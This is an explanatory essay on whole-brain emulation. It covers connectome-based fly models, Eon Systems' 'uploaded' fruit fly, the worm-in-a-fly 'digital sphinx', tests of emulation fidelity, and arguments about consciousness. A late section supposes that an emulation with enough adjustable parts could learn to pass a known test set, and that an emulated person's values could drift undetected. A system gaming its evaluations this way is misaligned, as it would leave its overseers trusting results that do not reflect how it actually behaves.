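Simple models do surprisingly well at some tasks. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and used machine learning to fill in the unknown properties. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* says such networks make accurate predictions in dozens of experimental conditions with only a few free parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a connectome-based model of fish larvae that predicts the brain activity controlling eye position, and whole-brain fly models that predict which circuits take part in feeding and grooming.

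These successes mostly involve circuits for sensing, reflexes and short-term control. Evolution has presumably fitted the wiring of these circuits closely to their function, so knowing the function helps researchers fill in missing values. But a person's memory of a particular conversation has no known function that would help them fill in a missing synapse.

How exact the wiring has to be also depends on the question being asked. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) concludes that in a fly larva, the number and strength of each neuron's connections determine the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring determines where inputs go. A model that roughly matched only the number and strength of connections could therefore respond as strongly as the real brain but send signals to the wrong places.

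Real neurons can tolerate some damage too. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Park and colleagues (2019) cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex. The neurons lost thousands of synapses, but their preference for lines at particular angles didn't change significantly. This suggests that an emulation could get many individual synapses wrong without losing that function, though the same may not be true of memories.

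### Which details store memories

An emulation of a particular person has to include whatever stores that person's long-term memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists what stores these memories. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular or subcellular details.

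The same people gave much less clear-cut answers when the researchers asked what one would have to measure to read a memory from a static brain. Most thought this would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, and most would ignore only details at the atomic scale or smaller. These answers may not contradict their earlier ones. The strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptors, so one may have to measure molecules to know the strength, even if only the strength matters.

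The survey also asked about a brain that someone had preserved perfectly with chemical fixation and cold, which keeps the structure but stops all activity. The median answers were:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Could somebody in theory decode at least some memories from it? | 41% |
| Could somebody in theory emulate it, using recordings only from other animals of the species? | 40% |
| Could somebody in theory emulate it, using earlier recordings from the same animal? | 62% |

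Answers to the first question clustered around 10% and 75%, not around the median. The rise from 40% to 62% suggests that many respondents think activity reveals something about an individual that structure doesn't. *How likely is brain preservation to work?* also takes the lack of dynamic recordings to be the respondents' main objection. Respondents who knew more about memory research didn't give noticeably different estimates of whether memories could be decoded. Fewer than one in eight of the people invited took part, so the sample may not be typical.

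McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains, in the hope of reviving them later, whether they agreed with the same statement about memory, and about 81% did. The same share said that if they could trace the neural connections in enough samples of a preserved brain, they would be more than 95% confident that the information behind the person's identity and most memories had survived. Another 19% said that no indirect measure could convince them. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who choose this field, and whose careers may depend on it, are likely to be optimists.

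Most people in the field reportedly want to preserve as much molecular structure as possible, since nobody can yet settle which molecules matter. But anyone emulating a brain has to choose which molecules to label before the scan, and the scan destroys the brain. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the most likely reason for davidad's plan to fail is that researchers may not be able to label enough of the proteins in the cell membranes.

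### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom think that emulation needs little understanding of the brain as a whole. Researchers who have a database of its parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment can run the model, and the brain's larger-scale activity will follow. For example, if synchronised waves of activity are important for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce them even if the programmers do not know what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers need some theory to decide which data to collect, and some knowledge of high-level behaviour to test the result.

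Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, disagrees. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes argues that the local rules are much stranger than this plan assumes. Some of the examples are:

- During breastfeeding, certain neurons fire together every few minutes to release a pulse of oxytocin. Researchers needed decades to reproduce this from the properties of the cells, although the cells were unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they wanted to explain. The model that succeeded in 2008 has chemicals leaving the cells through branches that normally receive signals.
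- An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid it, but one that feels sick a few minutes afterwards doesn't. Some neurons apparently keep a chemical record of the taste for up to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds would get data that made no sense.
- Many receptors don't open a channel when a chemical reaches them. They start a chain of reactions that can change almost anything about the cell, including its gene expression and its rules for learning.

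Byrnes also questions the idea that a brain consists of a few kinds of simple parts arranged in many ways. If it has as many odd parts as functional circuits, describing the parts is no easier than working out what the circuits do. Someone who doesn't know what a circuit does can't tell whether a simulation of it is good enough, and has little idea what is missing if the simulation's output is wrong.

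Some of this supports adding more detail rather than gaining more understanding. The chemical record of a taste belongs at level 6 or 7 of the roadmap's scale, and a model at that level might reproduce it even if no one knew its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom could also point out that the oxytocin model eventually worked from the bottom up. But Byrnes is right that the researchers succeeded by comparing their attempts with a known result. For most of the human brain, no one has a known result to compare against.

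An emulation can also need less biological detail when researchers understand what that detail does. If they know what gene expression does in a certain cell, they can replace it with something simpler or judge how much they lose by omitting it. Without that knowledge, the only safe choice is to include it.

A reply to Byrnes proposes avoiding almost all of the biology. Researchers would film a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors, then train a network to make a simulated mouse behave the same way, much as a student network learns to imitate its teacher. They would not have to model receptors, but the network would copy only what shows in the mouse's behaviour, so it would have the weaknesses of any behavioural match.

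### What a slightly coarse emulation could get wrong

An emulation that left out a little too much might still wake up, recognise its family and talk sensibly. Its faults would be more likely to appear in processes that take hours or years:

- Learning depends on slow changes in synapses, and also on proteins and gene expression. An emulation with fixed synapses could hold a conversation but would form no lasting memories. One with slightly wrong rules would form memories, but perhaps of the wrong things or with the wrong emphasis.
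- Mood depends heavily on neuromodulators and hormones. Drugs that act on these systems can change a person's mood, caution or interest in other people without first rewiring the brain, so an emulation that handled them badly might be like the original on a drug that nobody chose.
- Values change as people learn, and their moods affect what they learn. Small errors in either could therefore add up over time.

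Keeping an emulation's errors below the brain's own noise, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, isn't enough to get slow changes right. Suppose a trait drifts randomly by about 1 unit a day, and the emulation adds an error of 0.05 units a day, always in the same direction. Nobody would notice the error on any one day, but after 10,000 days it would total 500 units, compared with about 100 from the random drift. An emulation running 100 times faster than a brain would reach that point in 100 days. The brain may well have ways of correcting itself. If something pulled the trait 1% of the way back to its usual level each day, the error would settle at about 5 units, less than the typical random variation of 7. But an emulation would have these corrections only if its makers had included whatever produces them.

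This matters to people who see emulation as a way to make advanced AI safer. They hope to run many fast copies of someone intelligent and kind, which could then have time to work out how to build AI that people can trust. The case for trusting the copies is that they have the original's values. A week-long test can show that a copy has kept the original's memories and manners, but not what it will want after a subjective century in conditions no human has experienced. In the crabs, extreme conditions revealed differences between circuits that had seemed equally good.

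For safety reasons, Byrnes would like to believe that people can emulate a brain without understanding it. A program that perfectly imitates one good person, and stops working if anybody changes it, would be hard to misuse. If people instead build emulations by working out how the brain functions, they could repair a copy whose values had begun to drift, but they could also give it ten times as many neurons or replace its human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

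## Brain models that reproduce behaviour with the wrong internals

The fruit fly is the only animal with legs for which researchers have nearly complete wiring diagrams of both the brain and the nerve cord. Several groups have therefore tried to control a simulated fly body with a simulated fly brain. But making a virtual fly that looks right is surprisingly easy, so its behaviour can be very weak evidence that the brain model is right.

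### Predicting feeding and grooming from the wiring

The model behind much of this work comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It has about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, and each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest kinds of spiking neuron. The voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

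$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau},$$

where $g_i$ is the input it has recently received, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is −52 millivolts, $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, $g_i$ jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them, upwards if that neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. If $v_i$ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires and returns to rest. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to be active at once to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. Everything else comes from the connectome, from predictions of each neuron's transmitter, or from earlier studies.

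When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, this activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the same stimulation activated MN9 in only 1 run out of 100.

They then tested the model against real flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time:

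| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no extension" would have been correct for 87%. The more impressive result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that cause extension, with one false positive. Of the 164 predictions the team could test across all experiments, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

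Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both points. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this. By accident, a model is less likely to get such details right than to produce a plausible movement.

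The model treats all neurons alike and leaves out their shapes, direct electrical connections between cells, long-range chemical signals and internal states such as hunger. Its neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, which may explain one of its mistakes. In real flies, activating a neuron type called Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so Phantom has no effect.

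### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The number matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study. Most of those predictions were about the effects of activating a single type of neuron, and the model that made them had no body, so the 91% doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

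Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar or collecting dust, activate the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The model from the 2024 study computes the brain's response.
3. Software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, for example two for steering and one for forward speed.
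4. Ready-made controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses.

Eon's system leaves out the nerve cord, which in a real fly receives commands from the brain through over 1,000 neurons. The system includes only a few of these neurons, and Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They also added the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but describe its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the simulated fly does.

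Neuroscientists objected quickly. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model does the walking and smooths out any errors in the brain's commands. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. A script with three rules could probably produce a similar video: groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food.

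Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be better names. Eon also warns against taking the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

Turaga's objection is stronger for walking than for the choice of what to do, because the controllers would make the body walk whatever brain they were connected to. But the virtual fly eats only when MN9 is active, and sugar almost never activated MN9 in the shuffled versions of the model. The real wiring therefore probably contributes something, even if nobody could tell from the video. This assumes that Eon's engineers set the links between brain and body by hand, as they say they did. However, The Transmitter reports that the company used deep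 reinforcement learning to join the pieces. If training had shaped those links, the video would not be evidence about the wiring.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how much a trained link can do. They connected the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly:

- In the fly's body, 148 sensors report the angles of the legs and body and how fast these are changing. A fixed random projection mixes the signals and sends them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whether those neurons normally detect touch, chemicals or anything else.
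- The worm's 302 neurons influence one another according to the connectome. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the transmitter sets its sign. Nothing here is trained.
- A decoder, which is an artificial neural network, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. Reinforcement learning adjusts the decoder until the legs move like those of real flies.

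The sphinx walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole nervous system. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model reveals nothing about either animal.

It can walk because the decoder can turn almost any varied set of signals into the required movements. Suppose a joint has to swing 30 degrees each way, following $30\cos\omega t$, and the decoder receives two signals with the same rhythm but different timing. It only has to find suitable weights:

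| Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Weight on signal 1 | Weight on signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin \omega t$ | $\sin(\omega t + 60°)$ | −17.3 | 34.6 |
| $\sin(\omega t + 20°)$ | $\sin(\omega t + 110°)$ | 10.3 | 28.2 |

Both rows produce exactly the same joint movement, because the decoder learns new weights when the neurons are replaced. In the sphinx, the worm's neurons didn't even have to generate the rhythm, because the leg sensors fed them the rhythm of the fly's steps. The real decoder is also non-linear, so it is more flexible than this one. As with the flexible alignment maps, the learned part produces the result credited to the network.

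Brunton and colleagues infer that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, since all the learning happened in the decoder. That is very plausible, but they didn't test it, and a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked them to. Two reviewers also pointed out that the worm's nervous system produces rhythms for wriggling, which might help with walking. One of them suspected that a behaviour such as visual navigation would be harder to produce with the wrong brain, and asked how the team would have found out that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it to be.

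Testing a brain model on a new task is sometimes enough to reveal whether it reproduces behaviour with the wrong internals. After the release of a connectome of a male fly's whole nervous system, people posted videos of fly brain models playing computer games. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not have a full loop from sensation to movement. The model that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, could play one track but made little use of its visual input and failed on other tracks.

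### Random and rewired connectomes

A more general check is to replace the connectome with another network, retrain everything else, and see whether the result gets worse. The replacement is hard to choose. A network with the same number of neurons and purely random connections differs from a brain in many ways. For example, some real neurons have far more connections than others. A stricter control is to rewire the connectome while keeping the number of connections into and out of each neuron the same. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, the researcher connects A to D and C to B instead.

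Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used both controls on a model of the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. The task was to report which way an edge was moving. After five training steps, the control networks differed from the connectome as follows:

| Starting weights | Control network | Difference in loss | Difference in average activity |
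|---|---|---|---|
| From a trained connectome model | Random | +0.184 | +1.206 |
| Fresh | Random | −0.002 | +0.032 |
| Fresh | Rewired (five versions) | +0.002 | −0.011 |

The first comparison unfairly favoured the connectome because training had already fitted the starting weights to it. The connectome seemed to learn faster and with much less activity, but its advantage in loss disappeared with fresh weights, and its remaining advantage in activity disappeared with the rewired control.

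This doesn't show that the wiring is unimportant, because the networks may not have learned the task at all. None trained for more than ten steps, and the losses with fresh weights were about 0.52. A model that always output zero would score 0.5 if Dhiman averaged the error over the target's two coordinates, as is usual. The rewiring was also mild, since 250,000 swaps can move at most a third of the connections. The safer conclusion is that an apparent advantage of real wiring can come from an unfair comparison.

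*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a network with the fly's wiring that learned to control a fly body. Its sensory, central and motor neurons developed clearly different patterns of activity, while activity in a random network was nearly uniform. However, the random network matched only the numbers of neurons and connections, so the difference may be due to how many connections each neuron has rather than which neurons it connects to. Researchers can also commit to their comparisons before seeing the results, as in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026), which uses rewired fly networks.

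Shuffling the wiring made a large difference in the 2024 model because nothing in it could adapt to the wrong wiring. When researchers train part of a model, its success is weaker evidence about the parts they took from the animal.

### Perturbations and held-out recordings

A connectome model could pass the rewiring test and still work differently from the brain it came from. A better test is to make the same change inside the model and the animal and compare the effects, which is the idea behind interventions in causal abstraction. Shiu and colleagues did this by silencing neurons. Their model predicted that six of the neuron types they tested were needed for a normal response to water and that five were not. Experiments matched the predictions for five of the first six types and four of the other five.

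Nobody can test the sphinx this way, because a fly has no counterpart to a given worm neuron. If the model had a fly connectome in the middle instead, with the decoder trained as before, it would predict how a fly's walking changes when a particular neuron stops working. That prediction could be badly wrong even if the model reproduced undisturbed walking perfectly. This partly answers the reviewer's question about how to recognise a meaningless model.

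Recordings of neural activity are another test, as long as the researchers haven't used them to build or train the model, since a flexible model can learn to fit recordings just as it can learn to fit leg movements. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a virtual fly has the same internal compass as a real one, and comparing their activity both during tasks and at other times. The sphinx might fail such a test even as a model of a worm, since Randi and colleagues' similar simulation failed.

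### How many neurons a task needs

Researchers can also remove neurons from a model to find out which ones its behaviour depends on. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) did this with a published simulator of fly walking that has 4,604 neurons. Its developers had already found that 148 neurons are enough to produce a rhythm: one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three in between. Many properties of real neurons are unknown, so Mahdavi and colleagues tested this small circuit with 32 new random choices of those properties. These changes worsened the rhythm by an average of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing any one of the three neurons in between worsened it by 0.912.

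Which neurons are enough depends on how much average damage is allowed. With a limit of 0.05, the published circuit is the smallest the team found, and no other circuit of its size passed. With a limit of 0.10, at least three different circuits of 148 or 149 neurons pass. The published circuit would fail if the 0.05 limit applied to every random choice separately, because the worst one caused damage of 0.332.

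The task matters too. The search kept 155 neurons when the task was to produce a strong average rhythm, and 149 when it was to keep at least half the usual share of motor neurons oscillating. Apart from the 145 neurons that both circuits had to include, the first had ten neurons and the second had four, with only three in common. Some of this difference may come from the search, because the 155-neuron circuit can't be the smallest for its task if the published one does the same task with 148. The published circuit reportedly keeps the rhythm but loses the full model's ability to change its frequency with the strength of the stimulus, so someone who tested only for a rhythm would consider it faithful.

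In a model of the fly's whole nervous system, the search removed 62,844 of 176,422 neurons and reduced the quality of one motor response by only 0.007. Removing the same number at random reduced it by 0.727. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that all their results are about a simulator, not an animal, and neurons that are idle in this task may be essential for courtship or learning, so the result doesn't show that a fly can do without a third of its neurons. The results also depend heavily on the modelling assumptions. In an earlier model of part of the nerve cord, with no inhibitory neurons, choosing carefully which neurons to remove worked no better than choosing at random.

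### Testing an emulated person

A human emulation would give testers far more behaviour to examine. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes two groups of tests. The first covers the network's activity, including how often neurons fire, how closely their firing is synchronised and how they respond to stimuli. The second covers the person, using standard tests of memory, planning, language and social understanding, as well as questions about private memories. The emulation should match the original rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

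Such tests could detect many serious faults. An emulation with a damaged memory would fail to recall events that the original had described. If a simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons can become artificially synchronized. The first group of tests would reveal this, and would also expose an imitation such as the language model trained on a diary.

Tests would be much worse at finding small or slow faults. An emulation that had lost 1% of its memories would have a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 memories chosen at random. There will probably be no recordings of most of a person's neurons from before the scan, so testers would have to compare the emulation's activity with that of typical brains. This could show that the emulation was not working like a human brain, but it could not show whether the emulation was working like a different person's brain.

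Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, because living without a biological body may change someone's personality and goals. Testing early makes copying errors easier to isolate, but errors in learning or mood will have had the least time to build up. Later tests might detect a change without showing whether experience or a fault in the emulation caused it. Linssen and Koene also recommend comparing versions of a model that run with different settings, such as shorter time steps. If two versions of the same person had similar experiences and their values still drifted apart in a consistent direction, the settings would be the likely cause. This comparison wouldn't reveal a fault that both versions shared.

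Linssen and Koene expect developers to use the tests to improve the emulation. But an emulation with enough adjustable parts could learn to pass a known set of tests, just as the sphinx's decoder learned to walk because its training rewarded walking. Developers would need to hold some tests back, preferably ones that involve new situations and interventions on the network. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also note that people disagree about which capacities give a being moral status, so nobody yet knows what a test of moral status would have to measure.

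## Whether the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness

An emulated person could pass every test of memory, character and brain activity, and its makers still wouldn't know whether it felt anything. Consciousness here means having experiences of any kind. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it is like" to be a conscious creature, and presumably there is nothing it is like to be a stone. A faithful copy of a conscious person would say it was conscious whether or not it felt anything, because the original would have said so.

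So running a copy may never reveal a mistake about whether it is conscious, and the mistake would be moral as well as factual. Somebody who wrongly thinks that the copy feels nothing may run it through thousands of painful tests and then delete it. Others may let a scanner destroy their brains because they wrongly think that the copy will be conscious and that their experiences will continue in the computer.

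The main views differ over what a copy has to match:

| View | What has to match | Would an emulation on an ordinary computer be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | The right computations | Yes, if it performs them |
| Organisational invariance | The pattern of cause and effect among the parts, at a fine enough grain | Yes, if its grain is fine enough |
| Integrated information theory | The causal structure of the hardware itself | No, or not in a way that resembles the original |
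| Biological naturalism | Processes of living things | No |

### Fading qualia

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) presents the best-known arguments for the second view. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. A functional organisation consists of parts, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and inputs. What the parts are made of doesn't matter. According to the principle of organisational invariance, any system with the same organisation as a conscious one, at a fine enough grain, has the same experiences.

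The fading-qualia argument starts from the opposite assumption and tries to derive something absurd:

1. Suppose that a silicon system has the same functional organisation as a conscious man, Dave, but no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn Dave's brain into that system by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job, so that the organisation never changes.
3. Along the way, Dave's experiences must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
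4. They wouldn't vanish suddenly. If they did, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. They wouldn't fade either. Halfway through, Dave would be watching a basketball game and seeing faint pink while sincerely reporting bright red. He would be wrong about everything he was experiencing, although his reasoning was in perfect order.
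6. So the silicon system has experiences after all.

Chalmers presents this as a case for what is plausible in the actual world, not as a proof. People have attacked each step.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, rejects the choice between vanishing and fading. If an experience is a pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O, then the pattern stays the same during the surgery, but it becomes less and less clear whether the thing that has it is still a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but there is never a bronze statue of anybody else. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether the half-replaced Dave still has his original experience, but he never has a faint one, so he is never wrong about his experience.

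This reply has two drawbacks. It requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires that brain activity produce experience only as a whole. Otherwise, surgeons who replaced all the visual neurons first would leave Dave with his hearing, no visual experience, and a firm belief that he could see.

Sebastián and Martínez defend sudden disappearance instead. As Mogensen reports, they imagine that the vividness of experience, $H$, changes over time according to

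$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5,$$

where $L$ depends on the number of active neurons. If $L$ is slightly above −0.25, a vividness of about 0.71 is stable. If $L$ is slightly below −0.25, the only stable value is zero, so losing one neuron could tip Dave from vivid experience into none. Mogensen replies that nobody has any reason to think vividness obeys this equation. And $H$ still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down, so Dave's experience would fade after all, if only briefly.

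The claim that a rational person couldn't be so wrong about his own experience seems the most doubtful. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Dave's isn't. But Ned Block objects that Dave's introspection has clearly stopped working, and that calling him healthy because his functional organisation is intact assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Also, all the evidence that rational people are right about their experiences comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. Most of it consists of their reports, and Dave would give the same reports whatever he felt.

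John Searle suggested that Dave might know something was wrong but be unable to say so. He would hear his own voice describe a red object while he was going blind. Chalmers answers this well by pointing out that Dave's remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, so nothing in his brain could correspond to a new feeling of horror.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the silicon system has experiences, they might differ from Dave's. The dancing-qualia argument is meant to exclude this too:

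1. Suppose that the silicon system sees blue where Dave sees red.
2. Line up versions of Dave with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the brain replaced. Two neighbours must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue.
3. Take the earlier of these neighbours, install the silicon circuit that distinguishes the later one as a backup, and add a switch between the old circuit and the new.
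4. Each flip of the switch would then change how an apple looked to him.
5. He couldn't notice, because every process that leads to a thought or a remark would carry on exactly as before.
6. It is extremely implausible that somebody could pay full attention to an apple and miss this, so the silicon system must see red too.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), replies that people's experience can change without their experiencing the change. People do overlook surprisingly large changes in what they see, but repeatedly missing a change in the thing they are staring at would be much stranger. Chalmers first thought his dancing qualia argument stronger than his fading qualia argument, but according to Mogensen he has since reversed that ranking.

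Chalmers concedes that the argument can't exclude very slight differences in experience, such as between two neighbouring shades of red, or differences at the edge of attention. It also can't be applied directly to a circuit that runs 100 times faster than a living brain, as some people hope emulations will, because no one could be switched between the two. But one could slow the circuit down for the test, which leaves only the odd possibility that speed by itself changes what red looks like.

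### What fixes the grain

Both arguments depend on the clause "at a fine enough grain". At a coarse grain, a brain is two hemispheres that affect each other, and many things have that organisation. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioural dispositions, meaning what it would do in any circumstances. He expects the level of neurons to be fine enough and thinks a coarser level might be too.

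It isn't obvious why behaviour should set the grain for experience. Behaviour can also leave a great deal open, as a small example from Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, shows. A machine stores two bits, $x$ and $y$, receives a bit $u$ at each step, and outputs $x$. After each step, the new $x$ is the old $y$, and the new $y$ is the XOR of the old $x$ and the input. Engineers could build it in three ways. A recurrent machine has two registers that it overwrites at every step. A feedforward machine has a new pair of units for each step and never reuses any. A table lists the output for every possible history of inputs. All three give the same outputs, for as many steps as the feedforward machine and the table allow. Now start with both bits at 0, keep $u$ at 0, and interfere with $y$:

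| Intervention | Output over six steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Set $y$ to 1 once, at the start | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Hold $y$ at 1 throughout | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

In the recurrent machine, each intervention involves one register. In the feedforward machine, holding $y$ at 1 means setting a different unit at every step. The table has nothing that corresponds to $y$. Kanai and Ma conclude that the three systems have different internal organisations, and that a theory of consciousness may treat them differently.

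The table clearly doesn't have the same organisation, but the case against the feedforward machine is weaker. Causal abstraction allows one variable of a description to correspond to a group of units, and the feedforward machine qualifies under that rule. Whether it has the same organisation therefore depends on how strictly we match parts, and we can't determine that from behaviour.

Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on a system's internal causal organisation, then any system with the same organisation has the same conscious properties, even if people call it a simulation. They note that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also consider approximate copies. If a difference of $\varepsilon$ in organisation never changes experience by more than $K\varepsilon$, for some constant $K$, then a close copy has similar experiences. But nobody knows whether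 such a $K$ exists or how large it would be. A rough emulation would be enough if $K$ is small, but single molecules might matter if it is enormous.

### Living brains

Organisational invariance is the principle that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. It is easier to believe when that organisation is specified in finer detail, since few people would deny that two brains with matching molecules have matching experiences. But the more of a neuron's activity the description includes, the fewer other materials can reproduce it, so the principle becomes harder to apply to copies that aren't made of neurons.

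Seth draws on the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao to argue that much of what Chalmers imagines is impossible. Godfrey-Smith argues that a brain with silicon parts would inevitably work differently, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing all influence neurons. Cao argues that a silicon replacement would have to detect nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes, at an unmanageable number of places. Seth adds that some neurons apparently fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so even their firing is tied to staying alive. Cao thinks evolution has produced so many of these dependencies that they probably exclude silicon. This weakens the case for multiple realisability, the idea that different materials can support the same mental state.

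Chalmers anticipated the general point. If silicon can't do what neurons do, then no silicon system shares a brain's organisation, so the principle doesn't apply to silicon but isn't refuted either. That is a fair defence, though it would make the principle useless to anyone who wants to know about silicon. An emulator could also compute the spread of nitric oxide instead of detecting it, though this would take a lot of computing power. And a computer doesn't need to protect itself from a cell's waste products, so it could reproduce the protective firing without the danger that caused it. The two sides dispute whether that leaves out anything relevant to experience.

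The claim that silicon can't do everything neurons do is different from the claim that it would lack experience even if it could. Godfrey-Smith and Cao mainly support the first claim, but only the second contradicts Chalmers. Seth's own position, biological naturalism, is that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life needn't be based on carbon. He says that the arguments don't disprove the computational view, and expects artificial consciousness to become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

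One of Seth's reasons concerns energy. Digital computers constantly correct errors so that a program runs identically on any machine, which takes a lot of energy. Brains use very little, so he thinks their computations are probably inseparable from the cells that perform them. That may well be true of brains, but it doesn't show that a machine using more energy couldn't compute the same thing, unless the match has to be exact. Seth thinks it may have to be, since digital computers can only approximate some continuous processes.

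Critics also ask what is special about life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can draw a convincing boundary. Kanai and Ma ask defenders of biology to name the causal role living matter plays. If there is such a role, another material might be able to play it. Someone who thinks experience simply is a kind of brain activity, as in Mogensen's comparison with water, would reject that demand.

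### Integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to physical causes without requiring life. It starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as unity, and derives conditions that the physical system behind an experience must meet. The system's parts must affect one another in such a way that dividing the system would remove some of its causal powers. The number Φ measures how rich the system's causal structure is.

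*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates how far this departs from functionalism with three circuits that could control a tollbooth. Each has three on-off units, counts eight coins and then opens the gate. All three even go through matching cycles of eight internal states. But their wiring differs, and so does Φ:

| Circuit | Causal structure | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| A | One integrated system | 21.01 |
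| B | One integrated system with fewer internal relations | 3.64 |
| C | Splits into two systems, because some connections run only one way | Low for each |

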